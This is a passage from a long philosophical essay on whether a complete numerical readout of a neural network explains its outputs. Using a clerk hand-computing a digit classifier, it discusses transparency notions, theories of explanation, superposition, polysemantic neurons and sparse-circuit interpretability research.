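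Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape" and asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Someone could work out the temperature from the tape, but only if they already knew that temperature depends on the average energy of the molecules' motion. Similarly, the clerk has every value the network computes for one image but does not know what to look for in them.

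### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel, drawing on David Marr's levels of analysis, distinguishes three kinds of transparency in computer systems. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing how the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

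The clerk's work is most useful for learning about the run. Creel gives the example of telescopes on high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays can flip single bits in the stored data. One flip can change binary 0010 to 1010, turning a 2 into a 10. If such a fault had made the classifier answer 7, the clerk's result would have differed from the computer's. The two agree, so the sorting office can rule out a hardware fault.

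Run transparency also includes knowing where the data came from. Some American courts use risk scores that rely on a person's earlier arrests. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same crimes, the scores will be biased, and Creel notes that nobody could find this out from the algorithm or the code alone. Similarly, the clerk's printout lists the pixel values but does not record whether the scanner cut off part of the digit.

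As for structure, Creel grants that someone who traces every node of a small network knows, in a sense, how the code carries out the algorithm. But they would not know why the network classifies an image correctly, or how much each node contributed. Creel therefore says that the network lacks functional transparency. The clerk can look up the training algorithm in a textbook, but not the method that the network learned. The network might have produced the 7 because it responds to a horizontal bar, or because it responds to any dark pixels near the top left corner.

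According to Creel, Humphreys thought that breaking a process down into acceptable steps would also reveal the algorithm. The clerk is a counterexample, because the clerk has every step on paper and still doesn't know the algorithm.

### Which properties make a network opaque

If the clerk has all the numbers and still cannot explain the error, some property of the network must be responsible. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* examines five candidates: size, continuous values, nonlinear rules such as ReLU, hidden quantities without a defined meaning, and training on small batches of examples in a particular order. Søgaard tests each one by adding it to a model that people find transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque.

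Søgaard argues that nonlinear rules do not make a neural network opaque, since simple tax systems work much like ReLU, with nothing to pay below a threshold. Continuous values do not make it opaque either, because anyone can follow a rule about people who are taller than six feet and older than 15. Nor do hidden quantities, because people happily use "mass" as shorthand for volume times density.

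Søgaard concludes that size, by contrast, is enough to cause "inference-opacity", which means that experts cannot say on inspection why, in general, a network gives a certain output for a certain input. For example, a person can understand that a film review counts as positive because eight favourable words outweigh four unfavourable ones, but not if thousands of words matter. Søgaard found no example in the literature of a small model with this problem. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) similarly start from the principle that machine-learned models differ from traditional scientific ones only in size.

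This comes close to the superinterpretability claim, because Søgaard adds that everything a network computes is explicit and "could, in theory, be printed out". On this view, the only problem is that there is too much of it. But the example of mass makes hidden quantities look less of a problem than they are, because mass already has a name. A fairer example would be a node that computes 0.31·x1 − 1.7·x2 + 0.4·x3, which has no name. With three inputs, a person could still work out when the node responds, so Søgaard may be right about small models. Names matter much more in a large model, because size makes a system opaque when a person can't safely ignore any of it. Someone who knows an object's mass can forget its volume and density, just as a Linux developer can ignore most of the kernel.

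Physicists have such shortcuts. Anyone who knows Newton's law of gravity can say that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter, whatever their masses. The clerk has learned no such rule from eighteen days of arithmetic. Gambhir and colleagues count the ability to approximate a model as part of interpretability.

### How the weights came about

Lipton's algorithmic transparency is about training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a single solution. They had no comparable guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote, and the clerk's printout does not provide one.

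The printout also leaves out the network's history. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards a target set by each training example. The target is 1 for example A and 0 for example B. If A comes first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If B comes first, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. The final weight depends on the order of the examples, which the printout doesn't show. Søgaard calls a network "training-opaque" if experts cannot say by inspecting it how its training data led to its parameters, and argues that even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque.

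One could save every weight after every step. If the digit classifier's training took 10,000 steps, the log would contain about a billion numbers and fill two million pages. Søgaard thinks that such a log would make the origin of the weights accessible. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, are less hopeful, because even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how a network learns. One example is grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples. This surprised researchers even though they could record every weight. Stein and Raidl attribute the opacity to training's sensitivity to the starting weights and the data, and to feedback, since each change to the weights affects the next. They suspect that some of this opacity cannot be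 removed without changing how networks learn.

The table applies the main notions to the clerk's printout.

| Notion | What it requires | Does a full readout of the digit classifier meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Nobody withholds the values | Yes |
| Simulatability | A person can go through every calculation in reasonable time | Only if eighteen working days are reasonable |
| Theory simulatability | After a few hours of study, a person can run the algorithm from blank paper | No |
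| Decomposability | Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation | No, because the weights have none |
| No epistemic opacity | The person knows all the relevant elements | Depends on which elements are relevant |
| Run transparency | Knowledge of one run, its hardware and its data | Mostly, but not where the data came from |
| Structural transparency | Knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm | In part |
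| Functional transparency | Knowledge of the algorithm | Not of the one the network learned |
| Algorithmic transparency | Knowledge of how training works and whether it will succeed | No |

### Compared with a person

Søgaard also asks what people are comparing networks with when they call them opaque, and considers networks less opaque in practice than people. In one example, every patient with sleep apnoea a doctor has seen happened to have bushy eyebrows. A new patient with bushy eyebrows receives the same diagnosis and suspects that the eyebrows played a part. The doctor may not know whether they did, and nobody can print out the doctor's thoughts. If a network had made the diagnosis from a picture, an investigator could print out everything it computed, and could also change the eyebrows in the picture and run it again.

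Lipton agrees that people have none of the three kinds of transparency, and adds that the way they make decisions may differ from the way they explain them. Networks have an advantage here because of the access that supporters of the superinterpretability claim emphasise. But Søgaard also writes that explanations in terms of billions of neurons are "not useful explanations". A human sorter who had misread the 1 might say it seemed to have a bar across the top. That might not be the true reason, but the sender could test it by writing the next 1 as a plain vertical line.

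## What makes an account an explanation

The clerk at the sorting office can list every number that made the digit classifier answer 7. Whether the list explains the answer depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers of science disagree about that. Some hold that an explanation is part of the world and exists whether or not anyone finds it. If they are right, treating everything that determines the output as its explanation is much easier to defend than it seems.

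### Explanations without an audience

Philosophers call this position the ontic view. One of its best-known defenders, Wesley Salmon, wrote that explanations "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them". Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, quotes this and gives the example of the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell. Sodium and potassium ions flow across the cell's membrane and produce the pulse. In the ontic sense, this flow explains the pulse, and did so long before anybody had heard of ions. A professor called Jon can also explain the pulse to a class, but he does so by describing its cause, which is a different sense of the word. It would therefore be odd to say that "Jon and the ions explain the action potential".

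On this view, the calculation itself explains the classifier's 7, however long and dull it is. Craver allows that some phenomena may be too complex for anyone ever to understand, but adds that "they have explanations nonetheless". After Hodgkin and Huxley described the nerve pulse in equations in 1952, scientists still had to discover the channels in the membrane that open and close to produce it. The clerk, by contrast, already has the causes of the 7 on the desk. A supporter of the superinterpretability claim can therefore say that the critics' complaint is about people's ability to understand rather than about networks.

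An account can be clear to people without explaining anything. Suppose Jon teaches that tiny black holes inside the cell cause the pulse. His students follow the lecture and repeat it in the exam, but they have only the illusion of understanding, because the lecture is false. A clear and memorable story about a neural network can be false in the same way.

However, the ontic view makes access to a network's values irrelevant, although supporters give that access as their reason for calling networks interpretable. If the calculation itself is the explanation of an output, the explanation exists as soon as the computer has run, even if the model is closed and nobody ever reads an activation. Tomorrow's weather and every movement of a mouse also have explanations in this sense.

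Access matters only if somebody is going to read a description of the calculation, and a readout is a description. Craver argues that a description can be true without being an explanation. Snell's law correctly gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from air into water, but not why it bends. Anyone who hears the national anthem at a stadium can predict that the ballgame is about to begin, but the anthem does not explain why the game begins. A readout does better than either because it lists causes. But Craver also wants a description to include "all and only" the relevant factors, and a readout that is certain to include all of them may include irrelevant ones too.

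### Explaining something to someone

On the epistemic view, explaining is an activity in which people use descriptions and models to understand. *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016) calls the ontic view "fundamentally misguided" and argues that people primarily explain a particular representation of an event, not the event itself. The sender of the lost parcel would describe the event as "my 1 came out as a 7", while an engineer might describe it as "the output node for 7 reached 6.2". The clerk's sums explain the event fairly well as the engineer describes it, but barely explain it as the sender does.

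Craver also considers a lecture that is perfectly accurate but confuses the students because they lack the background to follow it. He holds that the lecturer has a true explanation but has failed to get it across. Someone who holds the epistemic view could say that the students haven't received an explanation at all. In the clerk's case, both would agree that the calculation took place, that the printout describes it correctly, and that the clerk cannot use the printout to tell the sender what went wrong. They disagree about which of these things to call an explanation. Craver notes that the German word for "explain", *erklären*, does not have this ambiguity, since it contains the idea of making something clear.

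Asking whether a readout explains a network to a person specifies an audience, so only the epistemic sense of "explanation" applies. The ontic view is consistent with this. Craver writes that the causal structures are often too complex and too "laden with obfuscating detail" for anyone to communicate them directly, and treats the design of usable models as a separate matter, "downstream" from what counts as an explanation. Interpretability is one of those downstream matters, so a supporter who relies on the ontic view can still use the word "explanation" but can't claim that the network is already interpretable to people.

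### The peg and the pigeon

Some philosophers think that too much detail makes an explanation worse, even for an audience with unlimited patience. Hilary Putnam's example is a wooden board with two holes. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) describes a round hole one inch across and a square hole with one-inch sides. A cubical peg with 15/16-inch edges goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches (15/16 × √2), wider than the round hole.

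Someone with enough computing power could also deduce this from the position of every particle in the peg and the board, but Putnam denied that the deduction would explain it. As Lugg summarizes the argument in *Putnam on reductionism* (1974), an explanation must bring out the relevant features, "not buried in a mass of irrelevant information". An oak peg and a steel peg consist of very different particles, but the same geometrical explanation covers both. Putnam thought this generality made the geometrical explanation objectively better, not just shorter.

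*If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point about a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a bend. A person who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and would be right to be impatient with a lecture on quantum fields.

Stephen Yablo turned the idea into a principle about causes. A pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets, pecks at a scarlet one. As *Proportionality* (2021) explains, Yablo prefers to say that the red colour caused her to peck, because "scarlet" is too specific and hides that she would have pecked at other reds as well. Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* (2001) gives a test. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Red screens off scarlet because Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target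 too, but scarlet cannot screen off red because nothing is scarlet without being red. A proportional cause is enough to produce its effect and includes nothing the effect didn't need.

Sober objects that there is a "difference between explaining too much and not explaining at all". The peg's green color plays no part in its going through the square hole, but its particles do. Similarly, scientists who want to know why smoking causes cancer look for the harmful ingredients in the smoke, and the chemistry is still relevant even if these differ between cigarettes. Lugg suggests that the long deduction may still be an explanation, though not a revealing one.

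Sober seems to be right that the particles causally explain the peg's behaviour, and by the same reasoning a readout causally explains the network's output. But this helps the supporter less than it seems to. Putnam did not mind whether people called the particle account a non-explanation or just a "terrible" explanation, and the distinction would matter little to someone who wanted to know why the parcel went astray.

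### "Both inputs were on"

With both inputs on, the three-node network outputs 0. One person might explain this by citing the last line of the calculation, 2 − 2·1 = 0, and another by saying that both inputs were on.

Suppose an engineer multiplies every weight and bias going into the hidden nodes by ten, and divides the two weights coming out of them by ten. With both inputs on, the hidden nodes now produce 20 and 10 instead of 2 and 1, but the output is still 0.1·20 − 0.2·10 = 0. The output is also unchanged for every other input. Any other positive factor would work too, so infinitely many networks compute the same function with different numbers. In all of them, the output is 0 when both inputs are on. By Yablo's test, "both inputs were on" therefore screens off the particular activations, much as red screens off scarlet.

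How much detail an explanation needs depends partly on the question. Strictly, "the inputs were the same" screens off "both inputs were on", because the output would also have been 0 with both inputs off. But a person on the staircase who flips the second switch and sees the light go out wants to know why the light is off now when it was on a moment ago, and "both switches are up" answers that question.

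Sometimes the arithmetic is the right level of explanation. If a language model writes one token instead of another only because the computer added some numbers in a different order, an explanation based on what the text was about would miss the cause.

The philosopher James Woodward judges an explanation by what it lets people say about what would have happened under different conditions. The calculation 2 − 2·1 = 0 does poorly by this standard because it doesn't show where the 2 and the 1 came from. Someone who knows that the output is 1 when exactly one input is on can say at once that turning off either input would have changed the result.

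A full readout includes the weights as well as the last line, so it does very well by this standard. A person with the weights can work out the output for inputs that are only partly on, which the short description does not cover. Craver says that a description with more of the relevant details is likely to help people answer more questions about how a system will behave. This is probably the best argument for the superinterpretability claim in the literature on explanation, because no other description of a network covers as many possible changes.

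But each answer requires a new calculation, and someone must first put the sender's question into numbers. The readout contains only pixels, so to answer "Would it have been a 1 without the short stroke at the top?", someone who can recognise a stroke must decide which pixels belong to it and how bright they would have been without it.

### Which details to keep

Philosophers who favour mechanisms do not always want more detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies that more details are always better, and accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be very unwieldy. In a fuller account, Craver and David Kaplan later argued that more relevant details make a mechanistic explanation better, and that which details are relevant depends on the contrast one wants to explain.

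The digit classifier shows how much this rule can remove. Suppose the question is why the network answered 7 and not 1, and that 634 of the image's 784 pixels are black. Each black pixel has a value of 0, so changing any of the 81,152 weights that lead from these pixels to the hidden nodes would not affect the scores for 7 and 1. Neither would changing any of the 1,032 weights and biases of the other eight output nodes. Without these numbers, 19,586 of the 101,770 parameters remain, and the printout shrinks from over 200 pages to about 40. The clerk still could not tell the sender what had gone wrong, so an explanation must also put what remains in terms that the clerk can use.

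Bradley (2020) argues in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* that both sides in the debate about detail are partly right, because an explanation has two parts, a statement of the particular facts and a general link from facts of that kind to the result. In an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, but anyone else's cough would have been just as annoying. The best explanation combines a detailed fact, "Bob coughed", with a general link, "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed". Details make the statement of fact more informative, but adding them to the "if" part of the link makes the link less informative, because "if Bob coughs" covers fewer cases than "if someone coughs".

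For the classifier's answer, a readout gives the particular facts in full detail, but it is less clear whether it also provides the link. A clerk who has worked through one image can say that the network answers 7 whenever the pixels have exactly these values, but that rule covers only one image. A supporter can correctly reply that the weights amount to a general link, since together with the rules of arithmetic they determine the answer for every possible image. A readout therefore does very well on Bradley's measure, the amount of information. But the condition for a 7 is that a sum of 128 products exceeds nine other such sums. Nobody can see that by looking at a picture, whereas a concertgoer can tell whether someone has coughed.

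### The mill, the Martians and the room

Several well-known thought experiments describe someone who has complete access to a system and still misses something. In 1714 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a thinking, perceiving machine large enough to walk around in, like a mill. A visitor would see parts pushing against one another, but nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that no machine could produce perception.

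The usual objection to Leibniz's argument is that the visitor may be standing too close. A person between the cogs of a real mill sees teeth pushing teeth, even though the mill is grinding flour. Similarly, a visitor to the hidden node h2 would see two numbers added together and 1 subtracted, with nothing labelled "both", even though the node responds only when both inputs are on. So Leibniz's conclusion does not follow. The visitor's experience is still a problem for the superinterpretability claim, because a person can look at every part of something and not notice what the parts do together.

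Daniel Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the path of every particle on Earth. When they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, they foresee each movement of the broker's fingers and each vibration of the vocal cords. In Dennett's view, they still miss something real unless they see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Someone would still have ordered 500 shares if the broker had used the other hand, worded the order differently, or asked a colleague to call.

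One objection is that beings with such powers could calculate all the alternatives too, and so would know everything about the sale. Dennett can answer that a list of alternatives is not enough, because the Martians would also have to notice what the items have in common, and once they did, they would have the idea of an order for shares. The objection works better as a claim that the Martians don't need that idea, since they can predict the market without it. People do need it, and they need similar ideas to predict what a large network will do. Even with the small three-node network, someone could list thousands of its endlessly many versions, with all their activations, and never notice that each one checks whether exactly one input is on.

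In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese. A rulebook in English says which characters to send back, and the answers are so good that people outside believe they are writing to a native speaker. Searle argued that the person still doesn't understand Chinese, and that running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

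Many critics reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do everything in their head, and still wouldn't understand a word. This dispute is unresolved, but it makes little difference to interpretability, which depends on the person's understanding. Even if the whole room understands Chinese, the person inside has carried out every step, as the clerk did, and still cannot say what the questions were about.

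The comparison isn't perfect, since the person in the room can't connect the characters with anything outside, while the clerk can look at the image and knows what a 7 looks like. With time and enough images, the clerk might find out which shapes make a certain hidden node respond. That knowledge would come from research using the readout, not from the list of numbers alone.

### A proof that nobody can survey

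Mathematical proofs are a harder case for the critics. The steps of a proof are reasons to believe the theorem, whereas the steps in a neural network are causes of its output, so someone who has checked every step of a proof seems to need nothing more.

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Their strategy fits in a paragraph. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They also showed that replacing any of these arrangements with something simpler would give a smaller map that also needs five colours. But the map was already the smallest, so no map needs five colours. The computer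 took more than a thousand hours to check the arrangements.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem was a new kind of proof. Mathematicians had expected to be able to survey a proof, which means going through it all and seeing that it holds. Nobody could do this for the computer's part, so in Tymoczko's view the theorem rested partly on an experiment with a machine. Paul Teller objected that surveying is only how people usually check that they have a proof, not part of what makes it one, and that there may be other ways to check. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof-checking program verified down to the rules of logic, which removed most of the remaining doubt about the result.

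Teller's objection is convincing about certainty, but it does not help someone who wants to know why four colours are enough. A program's report that it found no errors in a great many cases is not a reason they can understand. One can deny that any such reason exists beyond the cases themselves. Some truths may have no short explanation, and the same may be true of some outputs of neural networks.

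Even so, mathematicians understand the four-colour theorem better than the clerk understands the digit classifier. Appel and Haken devised the proof's strategy themselves, so people know what each case is for. If a case were wrong, a mathematician could say which part of the argument it affected. The clerk has the network's values but nothing like the paragraph about the smallest map to explain what they are for.

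### Why 7 rather than 1

In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He wrote the review for people who build AI systems. One finding was that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't name the alternative. Miller's example is a program that identifies small animals in pictures. If someone asks why it labelled an animal a spider and not a beetle, it is enough to say that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The answer can leave out other features that may also have counted towards "spider", such as the number of eyes.

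Another finding was that explanations are selective. People pick one or two causes and do not expect a complete list. They often choose a cause because it is unusual or because somebody could have acted differently. When a house burns down, investigators mention the faulty wiring and not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. Much of this research is about everyday events and human behaviour, so it may not apply to engineers looking for a fault. It also describes what people accept, which, as Jon's black holes show, is not always what they ought to accept. But it fits the sender of the parcel well, who wants to know why the network read a 7 where there was a 1 and would be content with one good reason.

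The clerk can partly construct such an answer by subtraction. For each hidden node, the clerk subtracts the weight to the output for 1 from the weight to the output for 7, then multiplies the result by the node's activation. This gives the node's share of the difference between the two outputs. Suppose 7 won by 2.5 points, with hidden node 41 contributing 1.9, node 90 contributing 0.8, and everything else contributing −0.2. The clerk can then tell the sender that the network chose 7 over 1 mainly because of node 41. This answer is contrastive, selective and correct, but it doesn't tell the sender what node 41 is.

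## What a single node's value means

The clerk's best answer to the sender was that most of 7's lead over 1 came from hidden node 41. Suppose the node's 1.9 points came from an activation of 3.8. Someone who knew what 3.8 in node 41 stands for could complete the explanation, just as a doctor who knows what each value in a blood test measures can explain the results.

### Scale and order

The three-node network shows why 3.8 means little by itself. The engineer in the earlier example rescaled both hidden nodes by the same factor, but one can also rescale a single node. Multiply the two weights going into h1 by 10 and divide the weight coming out of it by 10:

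h1 = ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2)

y = 0.1·h1 − 2·h2

With both inputs on, h1 is now 20 instead of 2, h2 is still 1, and the output is 0.1·20 − 2·1 = 0, as before. The outputs for the other inputs also stay the same, because multiplying the number that goes into ReLU by 10 multiplies the result by 10. But h1 was twice h2 in the original network and is now twenty times h2, so even a comparison between two nodes can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

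Rescaling does not change the product of an activation and its outgoing weight, which was 2·1 and is now 20·0.1. The clerk's 1.9 points for node 41 would therefore stay the same, and node 41 would still be twice as active for one image as for another. We can compare a node's activations across images, but we can't tell from the number alone whether an activation is high.

The order of the nodes is also arbitrary, so a label like "node 41" only gives a node's position in one possible order. If someone swaps h1 and h2 together with their weights, the output node adds up the same numbers in a different order. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering works whatever fixed rule the nodes apply, while rescaling needs a rule like ReLU. Rescaling fails, for example, with the logistic function, whose result always lies between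 0 and 1. A layer of d nodes has d × (d − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, which for the digit classifier's 128 hidden nodes is a 216-digit number.

A supporter of the superinterpretability claim can answer that a full readout includes the weights, which fix the scale and the order. The arbitrariness may also be limited. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), mathematicians have proved that under certain conditions rescaling and reordering are the only changes to the weights that preserve a ReLU network's function, though nobody knows exactly when this holds. But a supporter who gives this answer concedes that a value has meaning only relative to the rest of the network. To interpret the 3.8, a person has to know what activates node 41 and how its value affects the output nodes.

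### A node for cats and cars

Researchers have worked out what the values of some nodes mean. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image-recognition network InceptionV1, partly by looking at which pictures activate each node most. Some nodes respond to curves at a particular angle. The weights that connect such a node to simpler curve-detecting nodes in an earlier layer form a curve, with positive values along it and negative or near-zero values around it. When the researchers set weights by hand to follow this pattern, the resulting nodes behaved much like the trained ones. In such cases, a person can understand individual weights once somebody has worked out what the nodes at both ends respond to.

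Node 4e:55 in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these have something in common, the researchers generated images that activate the node as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared property. A node that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Someone who sees only a high activation for 4e:55 cannot tell whether the picture contains a cat or a car. They could look at the picture, but working out what an activation means gets harder further inside the network. If a node with five meanings feeds into another node with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

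Olah and colleagues also saw such a mixture form in InceptionV1. One layer has a node that responds to cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no pure car node and instead spreads "car" over several nodes that mainly respond to dogs. The researchers called this superposition and suggested that it saves nodes for other tasks. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. "Car" then has a distributed representation, which means that a pattern across many nodes stands for it and no single node does, just as no single digit of a phone number identifies a person.

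### Five features in two numbers

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show how this works. In their terms, a feature is a property worth keeping track of, such as "there is a wheel here". Real networks have to extract such properties from pixels or words, but the toy network receives each one ready-made as a number. It must squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover all five from them:

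h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Here x is the list of features, h is the pair of stored numbers, and x′ is the reconstruction. Wᵀ is the weight matrix W with its rows and columns swapped. Each feature is either absent, with a value of 0, or has a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces reconstruction errors, giving priority to important features.

The network stored more than two features in two numbers when the features were often absent. When every feature was always present, it stored two and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. In an idealised version of this arrangement, the stored numbers are:

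| Feature present | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To recover a feature, the network multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's row and adds the results. If only B is present, this gives 1.00 for B, 0.31 for its neighbours A and C, and −0.81 for D and E. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU then set everything except B to zero. B comes out as 0.69, which larger weights can correct.

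The method fails when certain features occur together. If A and C are both present, the stored numbers add up to 0.19 and 0.59. The same calculation then gives 0.31 for B, which is absent, and zero for A and C, which are present. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, two or more occur together in only about 8% of cases, so storing the extra features is worth the occasional mistake. Storing them would never be worthwhile without the ReLU, which removes the small leftover values.

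Someone who sees only that the first number is 0.31 cannot tell whether B, E or a weak A is present. With both numbers and the table, they can. A supporter could say that the readout contains the solution, since the table is simply the toy network's weights. However, the researchers chose the five features and knew which was which. In a real network, nobody supplies the list of features in the left-hand column or knows how many there should be. Rotating the whole pentagon by any angle would also change the numbers in the table without changing the output. Applying ReLU to each node in a layer rules out most such rotations and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with nodes, though they often don't.

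Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later reported that large language models show strong superposition and quantitatively match a toy model's predictions. The paper treats every token as a feature and takes its evidence from a model's last step, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible token. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), points out that these measurements support one interpretation of that step but do not show what happens in the rest of the network.

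If features are directions, like the corners of the pentagon, people may understand a network better by looking for directions than by reading individual nodes. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found directions in an image network that were more interpretable than its individual nodes, according to an automatic score that they had compared with human judgements. Sparse autoencoders are a widely used tool for looking for readable directions.

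### How many nodes people can read

In 2023 OpenAI tried to describe 307,200 nodes in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 read five passages that strongly activated a node and wrote a description. It then used only the description to predict the node's activations on other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that only about 1,000 descriptions, or 0.33%, scored 0.8 or higher. The remaining nodes aren't necessarily unreadable, because a description based on five passages may miss some of what a node responds to.

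Larger models seem to have more readable nodes, but these make up a smaller share of the total. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for nodes in separately trained models that respond to the same inputs. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of these shared nodes grew roughly as the total number of nodes to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many nodes has about four times as many shared ones, so their share falls to about 40% of what it was. The shared nodes also became more selective as models grew, while the rest still responded to a mix of inputs.

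Some of the apparent mixing may come from how researchers measure it. A node that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money might look polysemantic, although it responds to a single word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested standard scores on words with several meanings. Among the nodes they flagged, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form and did not involve different concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility that networks use concepts for which people have no words. A node that seems to people to respond to a random mixture could be responding to one of these concepts, though this is unlikely for whiskers and car fronts.

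The best recent evidence for reading nodes comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks, and found that about 200 nodes of Llama 3.1 8B were enough to make verbs agree with their subjects almost as well as the whole model does. When they asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method picked out 257 nodes. They chose 23 of these by hand for their especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" node made the model's top answer the state instead of its capital for most of 50 similar questions.

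So some single activations in an ordinary language model have a meaning that people can use. But the researchers needed automatic descriptions of the nodes, a method for ranking them and experiments on the model to find these few. They left 234 of the 257 nodes out of their summary, and they write that a reasonably complete circuit has too many nodes for a person to interpret easily.

### Inputs that already mean something

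The values that go into a network can be much easier to read than those in the middle. A bank's credit model might take in a person's age, income and number of late payments, which are concepts that people already use. Suppose one of its hidden nodes computes

ReLU(0.5·late payments − 0.1·years in current job − 1)

The node responds when the number of late payments exceeds 2 plus a fifth of the years in the job, so every five years in the same job offset one late payment. A loan officer could tell an applicant this, and the applicant could dispute it.

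If the same weights connected a hidden node of the digit classifier to two pixels, the arithmetic would be just as easy but would explain little to a person, because a pixel's significance depends on the pixels around it. Input number 407, for example, is the brightness of the pixel in row 15, column 15. That pixel may be part of the stem of a 1 in one image and the loop of a 6 in another, and it may be blank paper if the writer starts slightly further to the left.

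The superinterpretability claim is strongest for small models that work on tables of named quantities. For a model with three inputs and two hidden nodes, a full readout may be all the explanation a loan officer needs. The claim weakens as the model grows, because a node that combines forty named inputs with forty different weights is harder to put into words. People can read the tokens that go into a language model, but the model's first step replaces each token with a long list of unnamed numbers.

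### Labels that nobody has checked

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that readable names give people false confidence. His example uses a type of diagram that the computer scientist Judea Pearl popularized. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the model look easy to interpret, but its mathematics doesn't use them. The same diagram could describe how the season affects a person's bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. With random strings as labels, the model would look about as opaque as a neural network.

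Wentworth thinks interpreting a model means connecting the quantities inside it to things in the world, and a label does not establish that connection. A variable called "tree" might not track trees any better than an unnamed node does. He sees an advantage in neural networks because their nodes have no names to mislead people.

One commenter accepted the main point but thought the title went too far. The commenter argued that a model with five unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but that a model with a trillion parameters is not clearly easier than one with a quadrillion. On this view, hand-built models are easier to read because they are small, and they would lose this advantage if they grew to the size of a language model.

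Wentworth's argument is convincing for variables that nobody measures directly, such as "creditworthiness", but weaker for the inputs of a credit model. "Age" comes from the date of birth the applicant wrote on a form, which an auditor can compare with a passport. Such labels still need checking. If the bank enters an income of 0 for everyone who left the question blank, the "income" input does not distinguish people without earnings from people who didn't answer.

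### Networks trained to be readable

If nodes are hard to read because each one takes part in so many things, giving them fewer connections might help. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each node in these models has only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary network.

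The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as many nodes as they could without spoiling the model's performance. They removed a node by freezing it at its average activation. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

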